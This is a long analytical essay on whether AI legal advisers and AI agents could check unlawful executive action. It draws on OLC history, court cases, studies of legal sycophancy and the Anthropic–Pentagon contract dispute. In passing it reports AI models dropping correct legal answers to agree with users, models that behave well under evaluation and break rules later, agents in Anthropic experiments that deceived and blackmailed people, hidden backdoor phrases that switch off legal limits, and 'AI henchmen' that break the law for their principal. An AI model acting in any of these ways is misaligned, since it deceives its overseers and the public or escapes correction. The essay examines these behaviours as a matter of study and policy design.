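The AI memorandum could still matter if someone other than the president read it. An aide might show it to the acting attorney general, who might check the statute, find that the system was right and refuse to sign. This seems the likeliest way for an AI adviser to constrain a president determined to act, and it depends on an official willing to refuse.

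### Speed, scale and independence

An AI adviser could review far more decisions than lawyers can. In January 2017, when lawyers had to rush their review of the travel order, a capable system could have read the draft in minutes and perhaps flagged the question of what would happen to green card holders. Officials too junior to have their own lawyer could also consult it. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is meant to support more than three million personnel, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

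But it supports unclassified work, and the plans that courts are least likely to review, such as secret surveillance and military raids, are usually classified. A lawful check on those plans would need a different system with access to classified information.

An AI adviser that reviews every decision will also raise false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are unlawful. It catches 90 of those but wrongly objects to 5% of the lawful ones, or 495. Only about 15% of its 585 objections would then be correct. Officials would soon learn to dismiss them, with good reason, whereas they take OLC's objections seriously partly because those are rare.

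An AI adviser also has no career to protect, whereas Patrick Philbin apparently lost a promotion for objecting. But officials choose which system to buy and what instructions to give it, and its developer wants to keep the contract. An agency could tell its AI adviser to treat the president's and the attorney general's readings of the law as controlling, as Trump's February 2025 order requires of employees. The adviser would then approve whatever OLC had approved.

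### A dated record

AI systems can keep logs of who asked a question, when, and what the system answered. A contract dispute in Delaware suggests what such logs could reveal. In 2025 Krafton, a video game company, expected to owe about $192 million to the former owners of a studio it had bought if the studio's next game sold well. Krafton's chief executive, identified as Kim in the published court opinion, wanted to avoid paying.

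On 2 June a colleague warned Kim that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim asked ChatGPT, which told him the payment would be "difficult to cancel". When he then asked how to proceed without a deal, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included taking control of the studio's publishing rights. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the leaders, and in March 2026 the judge ruled that this had breached the contract.

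Kim had deleted the chat in which ChatGPT gave its discouraging answer. The judge learned of the answer because Kim had complained about it to his colleague in a message that survived. Other exchanges with ChatGPT also became evidence at the trial.

The case shows how a person who wants to act can go from asking an AI system whether he is allowed to, to asking it how, and get help with both questions. It is only an analogy for the presidency, because Kim was breaking a contract, not a criminal statute, and ran a company whose opponents could sue. He also ignored his human colleague's warning, so the case doesn't show that people take AI objections less seriously than human ones.

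In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination in its history, according to McMahon (2026) in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They told it to begin with yes or no and answer in fewer than 120 characters. ChatGPT linked an overwhelming number of the grants to DEI, including a study of whaling.

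Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that she relied heavily on the prompts and answers to determine how officials made their decisions. The government did not hand over some of this material at first, and when it did, the material confirmed that the government had misrepresented facts to the court.

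Nobody had asked ChatGPT whether cancelling the grants was legal, so this is not a case of officials ignoring an objection. But it shows that AI logs can become strong evidence against the government, and a log in which the AI warned that an action would be unlawful would presumably be even stronger evidence.

People outside the government probably would not see such a log in the cases where it matters most. The National Law Review (2026) reported that a New York federal court ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not protect a client's own AI-generated material. That ruling concerned a private client, whereas the government can claim secrecy for its deliberations, presidential communications and classified information. It used the first two claims to withhold the opinion on the boat strikes. Logs from the president's own staff would probably count as presidential records, which OLC now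 says he need not preserve. Officials who worry about the record can also decide not to ask the AI, as officials have long done with OLC.

### Would the system keep objecting?

An AI adviser, like a lawyer, can approve a plan by finding that the law allows whatever its user wants. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how easily 20 models or model settings could be persuaded to change their legal conclusions. The test used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could reasonably take either side.

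In the part of the experiment closest to an official arguing with his adviser, they first asked each model to decide a case from the facts and the legal question. They then gave it an argument for the side it had rejected. In some trials the model saw only the argument, as in a fresh conversation. In others it also saw its own earlier answer, as it would if the official had argued back. These are some of the results, using the higher reasoning setting where a model had two:

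| Model | Changed its answer after seeing only the argument | Changed its answer after also seeing its earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

The two Claude models abandoned their answers much more often when those answers visibly contradicted a user. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. Gemini and GPT-5.1 mostly kept their answers in both versions, so an agency's choice of system could matter a great deal.

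The models also changed their answers because of the order of the arguments, which has nothing to do with law. When Suttle and Lillis gave them arguments from both sides and then reversed the order, the winning side changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Changing an answer on a hard question is not always a fault, since a good judge should listen to arguments.

Presenting arguments from both sides largely removed the AI's tendency to agree with the user, because there was no single user to agree with. This supports Ackerman's idea that the president's lawyers should have to face an opponent. An AI adviser that receives arguments only from the White House raises the same concern he had about OLC.

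Models may also defer too much to documents that look authoritative. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. They gave models the relevant documents after quietly altering details such as dates and exceptions, and told the models they could disregard anything that seemed misleading. The models tended to follow false but official-looking documents even when these contradicted their existing knowledge. Larger models did so more often, possibly because they are better at following the text they are given.

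The experiment suggests a problem for an AI adviser whose files include OLC's opinions, even though the author of a badly reasoned opinion, unlike someone who doctors a statute, may believe every word. If officials had given such a system the August 2002 torture opinion and asked about waterboarding, it might have repeated the opinion's comparison with organ failure instead of pointing out that the opinion never mentioned *Youngstown*.

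The way officials describe a problem can have a similar effect. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in multi-turn legal consultations, found that models acting as lawyers could adopt a client's version of events without checking it, or invent legal support for it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) warns that a model given a role such as defence attorney may leave out legally relevant information that doesn't suit the role. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites experiments in which models agreed substantially more often with users who stated a view than with users who asked a question. An aide who types "I believe the president can lawfully do this" is therefore more likely to get agreement than one who asks whether the president can.

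Most of these experiments used invented consultations, summaries or exam questions, and developers have since replaced many of the models with stronger ones, which may be harder to sway. The results therefore do not establish how a system built for government lawyers would behave. They are still a reason to test any system an agency plans to rely on, by having someone argue with it.

### Asking again

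An official who dislikes an AI system's answer can ask again right away. A president who dislikes a lawyer's answer can also look for another lawyer, but this takes time, and the new lawyer has to be willing to put his name to the answer the president wants. Obama needed Bauer and Koh to defend the bombing of Libya, and Koh then had to explain himself to a Senate committee.

Officials who dislike an AI adviser's legal objection will sometimes get a different answer by asking again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 questions drawn from real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same question again, even at the setting that should make their answers most predictable.

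Suppose an AI adviser answers "unlawful" 90% of the time on a close question, and each answer is independent. An official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing "lawful" at least once. If the plan is plainly illegal and the adviser answers "unlawful" 99.9% of the time, that chance falls to 1%. Repetition therefore helps the official most on uncertain questions, which are the ones that tend to reach OLC.

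An official can also reword the question, leave out an awkward fact or ask another model. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok, so military officials can compare answers without leaving the platform. Comparing models can help catch mistakes if the official pays attention when they disagree. If he saves only the answer he likes, he is choosing among models as he might choose among lawyers, but with almost no effort, and nobody else has to know about the answers he discarded.

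The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on Trial* describes a similar allegation from outside government. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life claims that a woman rejected her lawyer's correct advice that her case was closed, got a different answer from ChatGPT, and filed 74 court documents over the next year. This is only Nippon Life's account, and the woman was a private litigant with no staff to restrain her.

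Approval from an AI system is worth less because it is so easy to get. It won't protect anyone from prosecution, and few members of Congress would accept it as an independent view. Its main use would be to supply arguments to a lawyer who can sign an opinion. In 2011 Obama's lawyers had to search for a plausible defence of the Libya bombing. If an AI system can draft ten in an afternoon, the need for a plausible argument will restrain presidents even less than it did then.

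### Do people follow AI advice?

Research on whether people follow AI advice is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed 70% of the recommendations from a tool that assesses defendants awaiting trial. Unlike the first figure, the 70% includes the many cases in which judges would have made the recommended decision anyway, so it overstates the tool's influence. Other studies in the review found that people often overrode AI recommendations.

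People may also ignore advice because of how following it would make them look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with an AI system's help. Concern about how others would see them reduced their use of its recommendations by 4.5 percentage points, or about 10%, and their accuracy by 2.7 points. The effect is small, and classifying images is very different from deciding whether to bomb a boat. But a general might feel this concern more strongly if he had to tell colleagues that he called off a strike because a chatbot objected.

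In the NEH case, by contrast, officials seem to have accepted nearly everything ChatGPT told them. According to Sidley, McMahon found no example of anyone reading one of ChatGPT's explanations, disagreeing with it and acting differently. The difference may be that ChatGPT was helping them do what they already wanted to do. *SWAY* cites research suggesting that agreeable models make people more confident in their existing beliefs without making them more accurate. An official who takes an AI system's approval as confirmation could therefore still dismiss its objections as errors.

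None of these studies tested how a senior official responds when an AI system tells him that a plan he badly wants is illegal, so for now any prediction about presidents relies on evidence from judges, online volunteers and a video game executive. The experiment would be hard to run because the officials would have to care about the plan and believe the consequences were real.

### Making a person answer the objection

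An AI objection would be harder to ignore if a named official had to respond to it. Kennedy's executive order already works somewhat like this, since a draft the attorney general has disapproved can go to the president only with a statement of the reasons for the disapproval. A similar rule could require an official who overrides an AI system's legal objection to explain in writing why the plan is lawful, sign the explanation and send a copy to an inspector general. The official would then be putting their reputation at risk, and investigators could call them as a witness.

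Officials who had to answer hundreds of mistaken objections, like the 495 false alarms in the earlier example, would probably start signing standard explanations without reading the objections. The rule would also have to require a record of the original question and every repeated attempt, or officials could keep asking until the AI stopped objecting and never have to explain anything. If the rule rested only on an executive order, the president could revoke it. Congress could put it in a statute, but Trump broke the statute that protected inspectors general, and the ones he fired did not get their jobs back.

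## What changes when the AI is asked to carry out the order?

An official who ignores an AI adviser's objection still has everything he needs to go ahead. If the AI is asked to carry out the order itself, it could refuse, and the official would lose labour he was counting on. How much this restrains him depends on how quickly he can replace that labour.

Suppose an agency wants to search a million private messages a day for critics of the president, and one person can read 500 a day. The agency needs 2,000 readers, any of whom might object or call a reporter, unless it uses AI, which requires only a few technicians. If its AI system refuses but another company's system will do the work, the agency loses perhaps a few days. It needs 2,000 willing people again only if every available system refuses.

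Even a refusal by every AI system would achieve little on a small job. If ChatGPT had refused to sort humanities grants for DOGE in 2025, a few staff members could have read the short descriptions themselves within a week or two.

### Why people refuse illegal orders, and why they often don't

Federal employees have some legal protection when they refuse illegal orders. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026) explain in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* that the Follow the Rules Act, which President Trump signed in 2017, forbids agencies to fire, demote or otherwise punish civilian employees for refusing an order that would break a law, rule or regulation. Members of the military have a duty to refuse illegal orders. (Sean O'Keefe, cited here, is not the Cullen O'Keefe who co-wrote the work on AI executors discussed below.)

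The protection is weaker than it sounds, because the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, may later decide that the order an employee refused was legal. Gotbaum and O'Keefe add that the administration has undermined the board and that most employees have never heard of the Act. After a court barred DOGE from Social Security records in 2025, many employees kept giving it access because they were afraid of being fired.

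Fear of prosecution gives officials a reason to resist unlawful orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) quotes Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a very powerful check on the executive branch. But an OLC opinion approving the action removes most of that threat, as it did for the CIA's interrogators in 2002. Human officials are therefore most likely to resist before OLC has approved the plan.

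### What an AI executor lacks

In a May 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI executors will by default have none of these reasons to resist. An AI system can't go to prison or lose a job, and it has no political or moral commitments unless its developers train it to act as if it did. They expect developers to optimise these systems for obedience to the president and his senior officials unless the law requires otherwise. The secrecy built into these systems would also prevent the kind of disclosure that exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

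The speed of AI executors makes this worse, because they could finish an illegal task before a judge had time to stop it. Victims would then have to seek damages, which are hard to win from the federal government. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that nobody could trace some online actions, such as hacking a rival politician, to the government.

An obedient system might still follow the law to keep its boss out of trouble. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principal and break the law whenever this serves him. A henchman would avoid crimes likely to land its principal in court. But since *Trump v. United States*, a president has had little reason to fear prosecution for his official acts, so the need to protect him would rarely stop a henchman from breaking the law in carrying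 them out.

The prediction about default behaviour may be too gloomy, because companies already train their systems to refuse some requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's AI model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic worked with the government to let the CDC use the model for its mission. Nothing suggests the CDC was doing anything wrong, so Anthropic was right to help. Still, the episode shows that an AI executor's refusal can last only until its developer agrees to remove it.

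### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues propose in the 2025 article that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when ordered to take them by their principal. They call this law-following AI. The agent would otherwise stay loyal, perhaps more so than most employees.

The proposal would first require a change in the law. Statutes impose duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so at present it can't violate them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. They suggest that Congress then fund government AI agents only if the agents follow the law. Before using AI agents, an agency would have to show that they had passed a specified test.

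The agents would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and care much less about jaywalking, but they have not settled on a full list. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most confident about applying the rule to agents that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and imprisonment, and see little need for it when an agent designs leaflets for national parks. Because their firmest claim is about domestic powers, it is less certain how the rule would apply to military operations abroad, where courts are least likely to step in, although the longer article does mention military drones.

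The agent would judge whether an order is legal by reading the relevant statutes and cases much as a lawyer does, rather than relying on programmers to translate each law into code, as earlier writers had assumed would be necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already reason about legal texts with some reliability and use search tools. They take this as a strong sign that future agents will be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

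They do not say exactly what the agent should do when it remains unsure whether an action is legal, but they think it should sometimes be free to act, because the law is often unclear and perfect obedience would be too much to ask. How much the agent would block depends on the threshold its designers set. An agent that refused whenever it saw a 10% chance of illegality would refuse a large share of the plans that reach OLC, since those tend to be the uncertain ones, while an agent that refused only at 90% would stop little except plain violations. Designers could sensibly set a lower threshold for irreversible actions, such as deleting files or firing a missile, than for holding back a payment.

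Telling the agent to consult a lawyer doesn't solve the problem inside the executive branch, because an important question put to an agency lawyer may well end up at OLC.

### Whose reading of the law should it follow?

Suppose an AI agent managed the White House's files in April 2026, just after OLC had declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and an official told it to delete some of the president's messages.

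An agent that treated OLC's opinions as controlling would carry out the deletion. It would also have helped with waterboarding in August 2002, since OLC had approved the technique. Such an agent could still be useful for stopping a junior official who broke the law on his own initiative. But it would not constrain a president who had appointed a cooperative head of OLC, and it would lack the private doubts that make some human officials hesitate even after OLC has approved a plan.

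An agent that predicted how the courts would rule would probably refuse to delete the messages, given the Supreme Court's 1977 ruling against Richard Nixon. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach more appealing than leaving the agent to its own judgement, because courts have the authority to settle legal disputes. The researchers would forbid the agent to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, none of which affects whether an action is legal.

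They also see the main weakness, and cite Trevor Morrison, who defended OLC against Bruce Ackerman, as observing that courts are unlikely ever to rule on many of the legal questions OLC answers. An AI agent asked to help seize Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 could have predicted that judges would decline to decide whether the raid was an illegal war. If it took that as permission, it would almost never refuse to take part in an illegal war. If it instead tried to predict how judges would rule if they had to, it would find few rulings to go on and would mostly be relying on its own judgement.

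An agent that relied on its own reading of the law could at least reach an answer about secret programmes and wars. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal system by acting on them. Thousands of copies of one model could also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a mistaken lawyer affects the matters she handles. Officials might also argue with the agent until it changed its answer, as some models readily did in the experiments on legal questions.

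The table applies each approach to the three cases. The entries for the courts and for the agent's own reading are guesses.

| Whose reading the agent follows | Waterboarding, 2002 | Seizing Maduro, 2026 | Deleting the president's records, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC's | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The courts', as far as it can predict | Probably refuses | Has little to go on | Probably refuses |
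| Its own | Probably refuses | Could go either way | Probably refuses |

The proposal does not yet choose among these approaches. The 2025 article leaves for later research whether Congress could require an agent to refuse an action the president has declared legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could, though they don't set them out, and they admit that the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. The May 2026 agenda asks whether Congress should reform OLC, or change the effect of its opinions, so that a biased opinion could not enable harmful uses of AI.

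The proposal for law-following AI should settle whether OLC's opinions bind the agent before it addresses most other questions. If they do, the AI provides no protection when OLC has approved something illegal, and those cases include some of the worst abuses since 2001.

Defenders of presidential control would object to any other answer, because an agent that overrode the president's reading of the law would be making a decision they think the Constitution gives to him. The president could also try to use government contracts to extend his February 2025 order on legal interpretation to AI systems.

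Giving courts the final say is also dangerous, because a single district judge could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues, who raise this scenario, suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

A narrower rule, borrowed from military law, could have the agent refuse only patently illegal orders, regardless of what OLC had written. The agent would probably have helped with the Maduro raid but refused to fire on the survivors of the September 2025 boat strike, since doing so fits the Pentagon manual's own example of a clearly illegal order. This rule would miss many violations, but it would be easier to test and harder to portray as an AI system taking over the president's job.

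### Would the design hold?

Even with an agreed reading of the law, developers would have to make the agent follow it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal half of the proposal but has doubts about the engineering. On the legal side, she points out that Spanish law already lets certain bodies that are not legal persons, including investment funds, bear duties and pay fines, and that Britain treats some investment trusts similarly.

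She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it later. She cites research in which models recognised they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In other experiments by Anthropic, AI agents deceived and blackmailed people without being told to, and often disobeyed explicit prohibitions. An agency could therefore wrongly certify an agent as law-following. She recommends monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do.

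O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan recognise this danger and add that an agent might contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits. In government, officials would have an obvious motive to ask for one.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that followed only a statute's wording might accept the National Security Agency's old theory that collecting internet records in bulk did not "acquire" them, or devise a stronger one. To reject such a theory, the agent would have to work out what the statute was meant to protect, and she argues that this brings back the disputes about human values that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

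She is right that the article doesn't show that developers would find it easier to teach a model law than values. But judges also consider a statute's purpose, and the statute's text, its history and earlier rulings limit how they interpret it. An agent could use the same materials. That would leave disagreements, but probably fewer than if a company had to decide for itself what was good.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

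The closest real test of what happens when an AI supplier refuses began in the autumn of 2025. It tests how easily the government can replace an AI system, but not whether AI agents can follow the law, because the company, not the model, refused.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for that work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which drew on both sides' e-mails and sworn statements.

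Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. It did not claim that either use was illegal, and a law-following AI would not have refused a use that was legal. The limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

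Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept and threatened two penalties. The Pentagon might declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act, treat the company as essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

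Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to a news report in the court record.

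The government's response went well beyond finding another supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked. But on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the company hostile in a memo of 2 March, wrote to Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal.

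The Pentagon did better under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and that the majority thought Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

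Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported that she did not think the Act treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Both rulings were in force in late November. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's decision did not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive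 in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### How replaceable was Claude?

The Pentagon's conduct suggests that replacing Claude was harder than Hegseth implied when he told Anthropic he could easily go elsewhere. A customer with equally good alternatives doesn't usually threaten to compel its supplier or take six months to leave. In April, after the ban, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic submitted those reports to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In September, nearly seven months after Trump's order, the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems.

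The difficulty gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to keep its terms. The Pentagon could still use Claude during the six-month phase-out while it looked for a replacement. In contrast, when James Comey refused to sign in 2004, the White House immediately had to do without his signature.

The government could also threaten Anthropic in ways it could not have threatened Comey. It had no power to make him stay in his job, and it did not bar defence contractors from hiring him. Other AI companies will have noticed the penalty. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that developers could not promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

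Their argument applies to law-following AI, because a company that trained a model to refuse illegal orders would be limiting what the model does, as Anthropic did. If the Pentagon had an OLC opinion approving an order, it could say that the model was refusing lawful work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried at the oral argument that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A law-following agent is supposed to refuse what the government wants when it is illegal.

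A single company is therefore poorly placed to build such limits alone. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so suppliers who object to the clause compete with suppliers who have accepted it. A statute requiring every government AI agent to follow the law would remove that competition. Officials could not replace a system that refuses unlawful orders with one that carries them out without breaking the statute, and a supplier could point to Congress's instructions if the Pentagon accused it of manipulating its product. The effect would be something like that of the division heads' threat to resign together in January 2021, which worked because one willing replacement was not enough.

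The president could still turn to human officials or secretly use a forbidden system. He would need people to set up and run that system, and they could go to prison unless OLC had approved it.

### Who elected the AI?

Hegseth said that Trump and the American people would decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes a similar complaint more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a conservative policy institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

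The objection is strongest when a company forbids something that Congress allows, as Anthropic may have done. Voters can remove a president who surveils them but not a company's chief executive. The objection is weaker when an AI agent refuses to break a statute, because elected legislators wrote the limit. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own values partly for this reason. When the statute's meaning is disputed, though, the company that trains the agent or the president who buys it will choose which reading the agent follows, unless Congress does.
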